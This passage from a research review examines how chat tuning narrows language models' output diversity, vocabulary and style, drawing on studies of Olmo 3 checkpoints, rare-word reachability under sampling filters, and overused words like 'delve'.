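Newer chat models also favor the number 7, as West and Potts found. Their tests with random numbers and rock-paper-scissors are useful because no answer is better than another, so a loss of variety can't be explained by the model dropping bad answers. A chat model that writes fewer kinds of story, by contrast, may have stopped writing the bad ones.

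### Following Olmo 3 through its training

Karouzos and colleagues studied the base model and every stage of chat tuning in one family, Olmo 3 7B. Their 13 checkpoints were the base model, three stages each of the Think and Instruct lines, and six RL-Zero models. The 15 tasks covered summaries, code, maths, factual questions, general instructions, short stories and contested topics. For the Think models, they scored only the final answer, without the reasoning.

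Averaged over all tasks, the mean embedding distance between answers to one prompt was 0.32 for the base model, 0.12 for the finished Think model and 0.11 for the finished Instruct model. The Vendi score, or effective number of different answers, fell from about 3.4 out of 16 to about 1.8. Distinct word sequences held steady or increased, so the answers lost variety mainly in meaning.

The next table shows where the loss in embedding distance occurred. Each number is a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

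| Training line | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | −7 | 93 |

On every task, nearly all of the Think line's loss of variety occurred during SFT. The Instruct line lost variety at all three stages and ended with slightly less of it than Think. In both lines, SFT caused the largest drop from the base model, although the dispute over lost variety began with RLHF.

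The "change at SFT" in the Instruct row combines two rounds of SFT, first on Think's examples and then on Instruct's own. The pattern is different when the checkpoints are listed in the order the Allen Institute trained them.

| Step in Instruct's training | Diversity left, as % of the base model |
|---|---|
| Base model | 100 |
| SFT on Think's examples | 38 |
| SFT on Instruct's examples | 62 |
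| DPO | 39 |
| Reinforcement learning | 34 |

The second round of SFT increased diversity from 38% to 62%, but DPO then removed almost all of that gain. So SFT can widen a model's output as well as narrow it, depending on the model's state beforehand and the training examples.

DPO reduced variety by 23 points in Instruct but only 4 in Think. Think had less variety to lose, which explains part of the difference, but DPO also removed a smaller share of what remained, about 11% compared with about 37% for Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the gap mostly to the earlier effects of SFT. When a model has already settled on one kind of answer, both the better and worse answers in a preference pair may resemble it, so DPO changes little. Differences in the preference data could also explain some of the gap. Instruct's pairs included multi-turn conversations and judgments by GPT models,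 and their answers contained no reasoning.

On average, reinforcement learning had a small effect, but it varied by task. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Instruct lost 37% of the base model's diversity at this stage alone. Code and summaries accounted for most of Think's small recovery. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that leaving out the KL penalty let Think again produce kinds of answer that the earlier stages had suppressed. However, Instruct's reinforcement learning had no KL penalty either, and its diversity fell. The experiment has no matching run with a penalty, so it can't test this explanation. Each checkpoint also comes from a single training run, and changes of 4 or 5 points might not recur in a second run.

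Olmo's RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, and none fell below 71% on any task. The reward made some difference. The model rewarded for following checkable instructions kept 99%, while the models rewarded for working code kept 88%. Grading code only as pass or fail strongly rewards a model for repeating whatever works.

The RL-Zero models kept more variety partly because their training changed them less. They solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. A judge model rated their short stories better than the base model's about half the time, as expected if training hadn't improved them, compared with more than 97% of the time for the Think and Instruct stories. RL-Zero therefore shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always cause a large loss of variety, but it doesn't show that a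 model can become a good assistant while keeping this much variety.

Temperature and overlap between the test sets and the training data are unlikely to explain the main pattern. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, and a higher one would probably have increased the base model's diversity and widened the gap. Six of the 15 test sets shared between 7% and 30% of their material with Olmo's training data, but results on the other nine looked the same. Differences in answer length didn't explain the ranking of the models either.

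### Do the example answers explain the loss?

Karouzos and colleagues trace the difference between Think and Instruct to the SFT data. Think's examples came from only two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Instruct's came from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Training on examples from a wider range of sources should leave a model with more varied output.

This is plausible, but the Olmo checkpoints aren't enough to establish it. Instruct's examples differed in more than the number of teachers, since they also had no reasoning traces and included calls to external tools. Instruct also started from a model whose output had already narrowed, and any second round of training on different material might have made its output more varied again. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that the recovery partly reflects retraining a collapsed model. The direct test would be to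 train the base model on Instruct's examples alone, but nobody did this for the released checkpoints.

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, isolated the effect of the training data. They drew training sets of about 200,000 stories each from a collection of two million machine-written short stories labeled by topic and type of narrator. One set had five topics in equal shares, one had 14 and one had 48. They trained a 2.5-billion-parameter model on each set with ordinary SFT, sampled stories at temperature 1, and had another model label the topics. Models trained on fewer topics wrote about fewer topics, and varying the range of narrators had the same effect on the narrators in the output.

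This experiment used one small model and one artificial kind of story, but the researchers kept the training sets equal in size and controlled how they differed. It therefore supports the claim about data with causal evidence, which Olmo 3 can't provide. In separate runs on a standard instruction dataset, Springer and colleagues found that models became less varied as they fitted the examples more closely, and that adding more examples of the same kind reduced variety further. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, found that drawing machine-written examples from several sources can reduce this loss of variety.

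Springer and colleagues then changed what SFT trains. They pretrained models on text with short labels in front of each passage for features such as its topic, place and characters. During SFT, the models learned to write an answer that matched a given set of labels, but the training didn't change how they chose the labels. When asked for a story, a model first picked labels and then wrote a story to match them. For the 2.5-billion-parameter model, average entropy over eight features of a story was 8.56 bits in the base version, 6.88 after ordinary SFT and 8.30 with the labels, so the new method avoided about 85% of the loss. A model can learn to answer requests without losing most of its range of subjects, although ordinary SFT causes that loss when the example answers cover few subjects.

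### Does writing out the reasoning narrow the answers?

Another possible cause is the Think models' reasoning, which might lead them to the same answer each time. In the experiment mentioned earlier, Karouzos and colleagues tested this at all three stages of the Think line by inserting an empty reasoning section at the start of the reply, so that the model had to answer at once.

With some exceptions, the answers did not become more varied in any group of tasks. The largest reported exception was short stories, where the mean embedding distance rose by 0.046, a small part of the 0.34 the model had lost since the base version. On a test of checkable instructions, the distance rose by 0.025, against a loss of 0.153. Accuracy fell by about 30% on the harder maths problems and one of the coding tests.

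Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss is in the model's weights and that switching off the reasoning won't recover it. The results fit this conclusion, with two limits. The Think models had never learned to answer without reasoning, so the test put them in an unfamiliar situation and gives little evidence about how they would have turned out if trained on examples without reasoning. The test also kept the rest of the assistant format, which Yun and colleagues found to reduce variety by itself, even at high temperatures, so part of the remaining loss could come from the format instead of the weights.

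### Larger models lose more

Springer and colleagues found that larger models keep less of their variety through chat tuning than smaller ones, even though they have learned more about the world. They compared official base and chat versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 at four sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and of Meta's Llama 3 at four sizes from 1 to 70 billion. Each model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another model gave every story one-word labels for eight features, such as the main character's name, the location and the genre, and the researchers measured variety as the average entropy of the labels.

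Larger base models wrote more varied stories, while larger chat models wrote less varied ones, so the gap between base and chat widened with model size. Springer and colleagues credit *NoveltyBench* with first reporting the decline among chat models. By adding the base versions, they showed that size alone doesn't cause it.

They also tried prompts meant to bring out more variety. In one, the chat model brainstormed ideas before writing. In another, it was told to write several different stories in a single reply. The second helped more, but the chat models still fell well short of the base models. Larger chat models also remained less varied than smaller ones under these prompts, except when Llama 3 wrote several stories at once, where variety stayed about the same at every size.

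Springer and colleagues suggest that larger models fit the SFT examples more closely and so reproduce more of their narrowness. Their results only partly support this. They trained models of three sizes from scratch with the same SFT data, and the table shows the entropy of the models' stories.

| Parameters | Base model | After SFT | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 1.38 |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 1.83 |
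| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 1.68 |

The base models became more varied with size, as in the larger families. But after SFT, variety did not decline steadily with size, and the middle model lost the most. The range of sizes may be too small to show the trend. Or the decline in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 may come partly from later training, since both companies also used preference training on their chat models, and they may not have tuned every size in the same way. The results from the official models show that larger chat models in these two families tell less varied stories, but not that SFT is the reason.

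### Why researchers blame different stages

The choice of baseline explains some of the disagreement. Someone who compared only the SFT and final versions of Olmo 3 Instruct would see diversity fall from 62% to 34% of the base model's level, a loss of about 45%, and would attribute it to DPO and reinforcement learning. The same comparison shows no loss for Olmo 3 Think. Kirk and colleagues also used the SFT model as their baseline, so their results could not show whether SFT itself reduced diversity.

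The source of the SFT examples probably matters too. The summaries in Kirk and colleagues' training set came from many Reddit users with no common style, and the resulting SFT model still had plenty of variety when RLHF began. Olmo 3 Think learned from two models and had little variety left for DPO to remove. As more developers train on answers written by other chat models, more of the loss should appear at SFT, though some of it may have happened earlier, in the chat tuning of the models that wrote the examples.

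In *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, on reasoning problems. During SFT, first-attempt accuracy rose, but pass@k soon fell because the models had begun to repeat one line of reasoning and one answer. Reinforcement learning did not reverse the fall, so they attributed the loss to SFT. According to Karouzos and colleagues, O'Mahony and colleagues found the main loss at the reward-based stage in creative tasks, and Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) found the steepest drop at DPO in story writing. All three findings could be correct for the models and tasks involved. SFT can directly teach the one right answer to a maths problem, but a story has many acceptable versions, and variety among them may survive until preference training favors some over others.

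Kirk and colleagues measured a loss of variety under RLHF, but Olmo 3 Think gained slightly in variety during reinforcement learning. These results are compatible because Olmo 3's reinforcement learning was not RLHF.

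## Do chat models use fewer rare words?

A model's outputs can become less varied in meaning while their wording stays varied, as the Olmo 3 stories showed. Neither result shows whether the model still uses uncommon words. Studies of vocabulary measure three things: how varied the words are within one text, how many different words a model uses across many texts, and whether an uncommon word is available where it would fit. Chat tuning could change any one of these without changing the others.

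### Counting words within a text and across texts

The simplest measure of variety within a text is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. It is the same measure as distinct-1, so it also falls as a text gets longer. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a study of methods for controlling what models write, notes that instruction-tuned models typically wrote shorter texts with a higher type-token ratio. Because the texts were shorter, the higher ratio doesn't show that those models had a richer vocabulary.

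MTLD, the measure of textual lexical diversity, reduces the effect of text length. A program updates the type-token ratio at every word and starts over whenever the ratio falls to 0.72. MTLD is the average number of words between restarts. An MTLD of 80 means that the ratio takes about 80 words, on average, to fall to 0.72.

Neither measure shows how large a model's vocabulary is over many texts. Suppose a model writes 100 stories of 400 words, each with 200 different words, giving each story a type-token ratio of 0.5. If all the stories use the same 200 words, the pooled vocabulary is 200. If they all share the same 180 words and each adds 20 of its own, the pooled vocabulary is 2,180. Researchers therefore pool the texts before counting. They also count the words that occur only once in the pool, since a high share of these suggests that the writer would keep producing new words if the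 sample grew. Both counts depend on the size of the pool, so a fair comparison needs pools of equal size.

The word-frequency curve describes the whole vocabulary at once. Researchers rank the words from most to least common and plot how often each occurs. According to Zipf's law, the frequency of the word at rank r is roughly

f(r) = C / rˢ

where C is a constant and s is close to 1 for ordinary writing. The tail of the curve is the part at high ranks, where the rare words are. A larger s gives a steeper tail. Raising s from 1 to 1.1, for example, makes the 10,000th word about 60% rarer relative to the most common word.

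A modest sample of text reveals little about rare words because each one occurs so seldom. In a web corpus of about a trillion words, "offenders" is the 10,104th most common word and occurs about five times per million words. "Precipitated", at rank 39,823, occurs about once per two million words. Interpolating between those counts suggests that all the words between the two ranks together make up about 4% of the corpus, or some 20 words in a 500-word article. If a model replaced half of those 20 with common words already in the article, the article's type-token ratio would fall by only 0.02. A large loss of rare words could therefore easily go unnoticed in any measure of variety within a text.

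### Testing whether a rare word is available

Awad, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Sampling*, studied rare words without collecting millions of words of model output. They took points where a human writer had used an uncommon word and checked whether a model could have produced it there. They call the result the Word Coverage Score (WCS).

The researchers first drew 100 words at random from those ranked between 10,000 and 40,000 in the web corpus, keeping only words that appear in a dictionary. The list includes "crimson", "folly", "jug" and "sylvan". For each word, they found ten passages in books published before 1919 and kept the 256 tokens before the word. A language model checked the passages, and the researchers replaced any that were incoherent or came from an index or a table of contents.

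They then gave each passage to the model under test and recorded the probability and rank it assigned to the word the author had written. If the word had several tokens, they fed in the correct tokens one at a time and recorded both figures for each. They applied a sampling filter, such as top-p at 0.9, at every step and counted a word as reachable only if all its tokens passed. The model generates no text in this test, so the result contains no sampling noise.

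The WCS is the share of the 1,000 word-passage pairs in which the word is reachable. Word-level reachability is the share of the 100 words that are reachable in at least one of their ten passages.

This invented example shows how chat tuning and a filter can together remove a word. Both models below choose among the same five words, and only the fourth is rare.

| Next word | Base model | Running total | Chat model | Running total |
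|---|---|---|---|---|
| First common word | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Second common word | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Third common word | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| Rare word | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.97 |
| Fifth word | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

Suppose the filter is top-p at 0.9. For the base model, the three common words add up to 0.80, so the filter also keeps the rare word. After rescaling, the rare word's probability is 0.12 / 0.92, or 13%. For the chat model, the three common words add up to 0.93, so the filter cuts the rare word. Its chance of appearing falls from 13% to zero, although its probability before filtering falls only from 12% to 4%.

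The outcome depends heavily on the filter. At top-p 0.95, the chat model would still produce the rare word about 4% of the time. At temperature 0.5 and top-p 0.9, even the base model would never produce it. The WCS also stays the same if chat tuning halves the word's probability but leaves it inside the permitted set, although the model would then use the word half as often. Awad and colleagues therefore regard their figures as a lower bound on the loss.

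### A small average effect and a much larger one from filters

Awad and colleagues tested seven pairs of base and chat models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek families. They used temperatures of 0.7, 1 and 1.5, with a range of top-p, top-k and min-p settings. The table gives averages over matched settings.

| | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Word Coverage Score | 0.290 | 0.277 |
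| Word-level reachability | 0.740 | 0.728 |

On average, chat tuning made very little difference to which of these words a model could produce. The chat models could reach 13 fewer of the 1,000 combinations than the base models, a relative loss of about 4%. About one more word in 100 was unreachable in all ten of its passages.

The effect of chat tuning varied widely between models. At temperature 0.7 with top-p sampling, the chat version lost more words than its base version in every family except Gemma 3 12B, where chat tuning made more words reachable. Llama and Qwen chat models stayed close to their base versions. Gemma 4 E4B, a newer and smaller model than Gemma 3 12B, changed far more. At its recommended settings, its WCS fell from 0.173 to 0.059, and the share of words reachable in at least one passage fell from 78% to 43%. A drop in WCS of that size in one of seven pairs would lower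 the average by 0.016, which is more than the whole average loss of 0.013. The drop may have been smaller at other settings, but a different choice of seven pairs could have produced a different average.

Awad and colleagues take the overall pattern as strong evidence that preference training restricts vocabulary. Their comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training, because most of the chat models had also been through SFT and the researchers did not test any checkpoint between the stages. The DeepSeek model in the sample, which lost a good deal of vocabulary, is a Qwen base model trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning. This is SFT, so something other than preference training may well have caused the loss.

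Sampling filters had a much larger effect than chat tuning. With no filter, every model would score 1, since a model gives every token some probability. With filters, even the base models could reach only 29% of the combinations on average. At recommended settings, the chat models other than Gemma 4 scored between 0.124 and 0.230. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the highest-scoring of these, could not produce 31 of the 100 words in any of their ten passages.

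Even an ideal model would be expected to score somewhat low. If its probabilities matched human habits exactly, it would still give a low probability to any word that most writers would not have chosen at that point, and the filter would remove it. The results for single words fit this. Averaged over all models and settings, "bedside" was reachable in 50% of cases and "bridle" in 43%, but "supposedly" in only 8%, although it is more than twice as common as "bridle" in the web corpus. A passage about a horse can make "bridle" almost unavoidable, while a writer can nearly always leave out "supposedly" or use another word. Over the whole list, a word's frequency correlated at only 0.29 with how often it was reachable. The score therefore reflects both how predictable a word was in its passage and the breadth of a model's vocabulary, so the difference between a base model and its chat version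 is more informative than either score alone.

The choice of books could affect even that difference. The passages come from Project Gutenberg, a free online library that developers often include in pretraining data. A base model may have partly memorised some of them, and chat tuning may weaken that memorisation, so some of the small average loss could come from forgetting particular books. Old books also use more words such as "doubtless" and "sylvan", which a modern writer might reasonably avoid.

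All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters. Springer and colleagues found that larger models lose more variety in their stories, but there are no comparable figures here for vocabulary. The most serious limitation is that the chat models were continuing plain passages from books, with no request to answer, which is not how people normally use them.

### Predicting human text and writing their own

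Earlier work had already compared base and chat models on human text, using a broader measure than the WCS. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts a text of T tokens:

perplexity = 2^[−(1/T) × Σ log₂ P(xₜ | earlier tokens)]

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens at every step. A lower perplexity means better predictions. If people chose among the five words in the example above in exactly the base model's proportions, the base model's perplexity would be 4.3 and the chat model's would be 5.3, because the chat model puts too much probability on the first word and too little on the other four. The rare word accounts for only part of the increase. Perplexity uses the model's full probabilities, so it reflects a drop in a word's probability even when no filter removes the word, but it can't show whether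 rare words lose more probability than common ones.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, compared base versions of Llama 2 and an early OLMo model with chat models built on them. They measured perplexity on nine collections of text, including web pages, scientific papers, news stories published after the models' release, and conversations with chat assistants. The chat models predicted the text worse than their base models on all nine collections, even the assistant conversations, which resemble the material that developers use in chat tuning.

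Li and colleagues trained both the base and the chat models further on text from each collection, and the chat models still predicted it worse. This suggests that the gap wasn't just due to chat models having less recent training in continuing documents. Li and colleagues also counted how many wrong tokens each model ranked above the right one, regardless of the exact probabilities. The Llama 2 chat model did poorly on this measure too, so overconfidence alone doesn't explain its worse predictions.

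Newer studies have found the same loss. *Information Capacity* (2025) compared how well models could compress text before and after chat tuning. Compression is another measure of prediction, because text takes fewer bits to store when a model gives it a higher probability. Chat tuning made modern models worse at compression. In *BehaviorBox* (2025), perplexity was more than 4 points higher for Llama 2 7B Chat than for its base model, and almost 3 points higher for a version of OLMo 7B trained with DPO.

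*BehaviorBox* also groups words that appear in similar contexts and finds the groups that one model predicts better than the other. For Llama 2 7B, it found 26 such groups, and the chat model was better on 17 of them despite its worse overall perplexity. The chat model was better at a wide range of narrative style features and some grammatical constructions, while the base model was better at source attributions and archival formatting. In the OLMo comparison, the base model did better on some individual names and words. A higher perplexity therefore doesn't mean that a model is worse at predicting words across the whole vocabulary. Much of the difference can come from kinds of documents that an assistant rarely has to write.

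Li and colleagues' most relevant result for rare words comes from counting the tokens that models gave a probability above 0.00000001 at each step. On human text, the count was slightly higher for chat models than for base models. When the chat models continued their own text, their count fell far below that of the base models. The base models' count changed much less between human text and their own.

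That threshold is so low that a token near it would almost never appear, so the count describes only the extreme tail of the probabilities. The chat models also put more probability on the most likely token. On their own text, they gave it an average probability of nearly 0.9, while the base models averaged well below 0.7 on both human text and their own. When one token has a probability of 0.9 or more, top-p sampling at 0.9 excludes every other token, rare or common.

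This suggests that the WCS underestimates the loss in ordinary use, because it tests chat models on human prose, where their probabilities are less concentrated than in their own answers. But the chat models Li and colleagues tested are old, and a sharper distribution doesn't necessarily remove rare words. If the most probable word is uncommon, as a technical term often is, a sharper distribution makes it more frequent. A direct test would have base and chat versions of one model write several million words on the same subjects, at several temperatures and without a filter. It would then count the words from the 10,000 to 40,000 band in each version's output.

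### Did Olmo 3's vocabulary grow?

The Olmo 3 results seem to show the opposite. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety of wording with EAD, the length-adjusted score for distinct word sequences, averaged over sequences of one to five words. Most of the rise on short stories mentioned earlier, from 0.23 to 0.80, came during SFT. Across all 15 tasks, the average rose from 0.42 to about 0.58 in both the Think and the Instruct models.

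The table shows some of the tasks. The lengths are averages over all 13 checkpoints. Karouzos and colleagues also ran the base model at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.7. The other scores are for temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95.

| Task | Answer length in words | Base, temperature 0.6 | Base, temperature 1.0 | Instruct | Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests from real users | 872 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
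| Contested topics | 723 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Short stories | 704 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 283 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Short news summaries (XSum) | 158 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| School maths problems | 137 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.32 |

If the base model repeated itself at the low temperature of 0.6, its EAD would fall regardless of the size of its vocabulary. Repetition is hard to escape once it begins, because a phrase that has already appeared several times becomes a very likely continuation, and a low temperature favours likely continuations. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, a continuation made up of repetitions had one of the lowest perplexities in a set of examples, meaning that the scoring model assigned its tokens high probability.

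Karouzos and colleagues did not measure repetition, but their scores show several signs of it. Ordinary prose seldom repeats a run of four or five words, so an average of 0.23 is hard to reach unless much of the text is repeated. The base model's 16 stories for a prompt differed more in meaning than its answers on any other task did, so many of the stories probably repeated their own phrases rather than one another's.

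Answer length also fits this explanation, since a longer answer gives a model more chances to start repeating itself. The base model had its four lowest scores on the four tasks with the longest answers. Both finished chat models scored higher than the base model on every task where answers averaged more than 280 words. They scored lower on five of the seven tasks with shorter answers.

The RL-Zero models received no reward for writing stories, yet their EAD on stories was between 0.29 and 0.40, higher than the base model's. Training on equations and programs is unlikely to have enlarged their vocabulary for fiction. A more plausible explanation is that they repeated themselves slightly less, although nobody has checked the texts for this.

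The base model's results at temperature 1.0 partly test whether its low temperature caused its low scores relative to the chat models. Raising the temperature closed about a fifth of the gap with Think on stories. Averaged over all 15 tasks, it closed more than half of the gap, and Think then beat the base model on only eight tasks. But the test also lowered top-p from 0.95 to 0.7, which removes more of the unlikely words and so makes repetition more likely. The results therefore don't show how much of the gap would remain at temperature 1.0 with a higher top-p, and the chat models did not get the same change of settings.

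Repetition by the base model therefore probably explains much of the rise in EAD scores for stories, though the published scores aren't enough to calculate exactly how much. Any remaining rise would show more varied wording but not necessarily more rare words, since EAD ignores how common a word is. On the short news summaries, where the base model had less room to repeat itself, both chat models' wording was less varied than the base model's.

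Diversity scores based on short word sequences can also hide repetition between answers. Li and colleagues collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts, adjusting top-p so that the base and chat models scored similarly on this kind of diversity. On average, the most common ten-word sequence in the chat model's answers to a prompt appeared in about 60 of the 100, nearly twice as many as for the base model. The chat model's answers repeated long passages word for word and varied mostly in the text between them.

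### Comparing chat models with human writers

Many studies of vocabulary compare a chat model's writing with human writing and include no base model. One is Fredrick and Craven (2025), which compared ChatGPT's essays with students' essays. Awad and colleagues cite it as evidence that some models have lower lexical diversity than people. Such comparisons can describe a particular chat model's output, but they can't isolate the effect of chat tuning without the base model.

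Martínez and colleagues (2025) found that the lexical richness of ChatGPT's output depended strongly on temperature, the role assigned in the prompt, and the presence penalty, which makes words less likely once they have appeared. Results from a study that uses only the default settings may therefore not hold at other settings. The comparison with human writing also depends on which writers are chosen, since a model may use a wider vocabulary than a group of students but a narrower one than a group of novelists.

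According to Awad and colleagues, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) found that word frequencies in the output of leading models from several companies follow a two-parameter variant of Zipf's law, and that they fall faster among rare words than in human writing. Awad and colleagues conclude that chat tuning limits the depth of a model's vocabulary. That may be right, but a low temperature or a top-p filter would steepen this drop even if the model's own probabilities matched human writing perfectly. The mix of texts could also steepen it, because human corpora contain local news, manuals, poems and court records, while a sample of model output contains only what the researchers asked for.

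If the result holds, it applies to rare words as a group. Chat models could still use a few uncommon words, such as "delve", more often than people do while using most other rare words less often.

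## Do chat models write in one voice?

A writer's voice consists of habits that persist across subjects. Researchers can count many of them directly, such as favourite words, grammatical constructions, punctuation, bullet points and discourse markers like "in conclusion". For others, such as who narrates a story or what attitude the writer takes, they need a person or a second model to label the text.

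Chat tuning could change a model's average habits, such as how often it uses "delve". It could also make the model's texts vary less, so that a letter, a joke and a forum comment all sound like the same writer. A model that overuses "delve" may still write in many voices. Most research on overused words measures only the average, so it can show that chat models have a recognisable style, but not that they write everything in one voice.

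### Words that become more common after chat tuning

After ChatGPT's release, words such as "delve" and "intricate" suddenly became much more common in scientific writing. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, investigated whether preference training could explain why chat models use such words so often.

They took 9,853 abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research. The abstracts were from 2020, before ChatGPT existed. They gave the first half of each abstract to the base and chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B and asked both to continue it. GPT-4o then removed repeated sentences and remarks such as "Certainly, here is", which left more than two million words from each model. A program counted forms of the same word together, such as "delve" and "delves", but counted nouns and verbs separately. The table shows some of the words that became more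 common, in uses per million words.

| Word | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| secondly | 6.1 | 103.4 |
| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 |
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

"Nuanced" had the largest relative increase, more than 8,300%. That percentage is unreliable, because the base model's rate of 0.6 uses per million amounts to only one or two uses in all of its text, but the chat model clearly used the word far more often. "Radar" is on the list because several of the abstracts were about radar, and the chat model kept using the word in its continuations while the base model did not. Some entries therefore reflect how closely a model stays on topic rather than its style.

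The chat model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of those significantly more often than the human authors had in the real second halves. The list included 28 of 32 words that earlier researchers had identified as typical of AI writing. Most of the vocabulary that readers associate with AI therefore became more common in this model during chat tuning.

The comparison can't show which stage was responsible, since Meta used both SFT and DPO. Juzek and Ward think DPO is the more likely cause because they know of no evidence that SFT leads to overused words. But if another chat model wrote the SFT examples, they could pass on the words that model overuses.

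### Do people prefer texts that contain these words?

Juzek and Ward looked for more direct evidence of a link to preference training. They had GPT-4o reduce 50 abstracts to keywords and Llama's chat version write 500 new abstracts of about 100 words from each set of keywords. They scored each version by adding up its words' percentage increases from the earlier comparison and dividing by 1,000. They discarded versions containing "delve" or any of 20 other notorious words, because many readers have learned to dislike them. For each original abstract, they paired the highest-scoring version with the lowest-scoring one, matched for length, and kept the 30 pairs with the largest differences. In these pairs, the high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring ones 1.7.

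A few words dominate this score. One use of "nuanced" adds about 8.3 points, more than the average gap between the two versions in a pair.

The 400 participants came from countries in the Global South, where AI companies often hire raters. Each was asked to compare 20 pairs. Many failed attention checks or answered too quickly, and 4,039 of a possible 8,000 ratings remained after exclusions. Participants chose the high-scoring version 52.4% of the time.

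The statistical evidence for this preference is weaker than it first appears. Juzek and Ward's main test gives p < 0.01, but it treats ratings as independent even though each person rated up to 20 pairs and each pair received about 135 ratings. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. Its reported p < 0.001 tests whether the share choosing the high-scoring version differs from zero, but the share should be compared with 50%. The published figures imply a standard error of about 0.016, which puts 52.4% only 1.5 standard errors above 50% (p ≈ 0.13). A small preference is plausible, but this experiment doesn't firmly establish it.

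When the high-scoring version contained "nuanced", readers chose it only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this after the fact and suggest that the word stood out to readers, as "delve" does. If so, raters who worked before these words became notorious may have reacted differently.

Even a slight preference could matter, because preference training uses very many comparisons. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), which Juzek and Ward cite, found that small biases in preference data led to large changes in how often models used formatting such as bold type and emoji. But Juzek and Ward did not train a model on their participants' choices, so their experiment identifies a possible cause but does not show that it affected Llama. A direct test would train copies of one SFT model on preference data with and without a bias toward these words. Juzek and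 Ward also leave open whether age, dialect or hurried reading would explain such a preference.

### Base models have habits too

In *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026) extended the comparison to 42,000 abstracts and six model families (Falcon, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Yi). They took a 50-word stretch from each continuation and a matching stretch from the human original, and recorded which words appeared in each. A word's overuse is the share of model stretches that contain it minus the share of human stretches that do. The table gives averages over the six families, in percentage points. For words outside the published rankings, it shows the highest value they could have had.

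| Word | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| result (noun) | 13.2 | at most 4.4 |
| that (conjunction) | 12.7 | 6.5 |
| suggest | 9.6 | 9.3 |
| also | 9.4 | at most 4.4 |
| these | 2.2 | 16.2 |
| to (before a verb) | at most 2.1 | 12.3 |
| furthermore | at most 2.1 | 7.7 |

The base models already had strong habits, and chat tuning weakened some of them, such as the overuse of "result" and "also", while introducing others. "Suggest" was as overused before chat tuning as after it, so anyone who compared chat models only with human writers would wrongly attribute this habit to tuning. The largest changes were in grammar more than vocabulary, and chat models used infinitives and the word "these" much more often.

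When Juzek and colleagues counted all words, chat models used words more like humans than base models did in five of the six families, all except Llama. When they counted only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, the base models were closer to human usage in four of the six. Whether chat tuning makes a model's style less human therefore depends partly on which words a study counts.

To estimate how much overuse arose after pretraining, Juzek and colleagues defined a "triangulated preference shift". If H, B and C are the shares of stretches containing a word in human, base and chat text, then:

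shift = min(C − H, C − B) − max(0, B − H)

If a word appears in 10% of human stretches, 12% of base stretches and 20% of chat stretches, its shift is the 8-point rise from base to chat minus the 2-point rise from human to base, or 6 percentage points. "Furthermore", "additionally", "highlight" and "crucial" all scored highly. The formula is strict because it subtracts the base model's overuse twice. If the base model's share were 18%, the shift would be −6 points, even though the chat model would still use the word more often than the base model. Despite its name, the score can't isolate the effect of preference training. Juzek and colleagues tested only base models and finished chat models, so any shift could have come from supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

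Every model was also set to output the most likely token at each step, which may account for some of the base models' overuse of "result".

The two studies highlight different words because the first measured relative increases and the second measured absolute ones. At 51 uses per million words, "nuanced" would appear in only about 0.3% of 50-word stretches, so its large relative increase is a tiny absolute increase in the second study.

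### Does chat tuning make any difference to style?

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, argues that chat tuning does not cause the familiar AI style. Five base models, five open chat models and three commercial ones each produced 1,000 texts at temperature 0.7 from 15 essay prompts on topics such as remote work. Mahapatra counted 24 features, including headers, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", and divided each feature's rate by its rate in a sample of pretraining text, taken from Dolma for the OLMo models and the Pile for the rest. Averaged over all 13 models, headers were about 169 times as common as in the reference text, and semicolons were about 3% as common.

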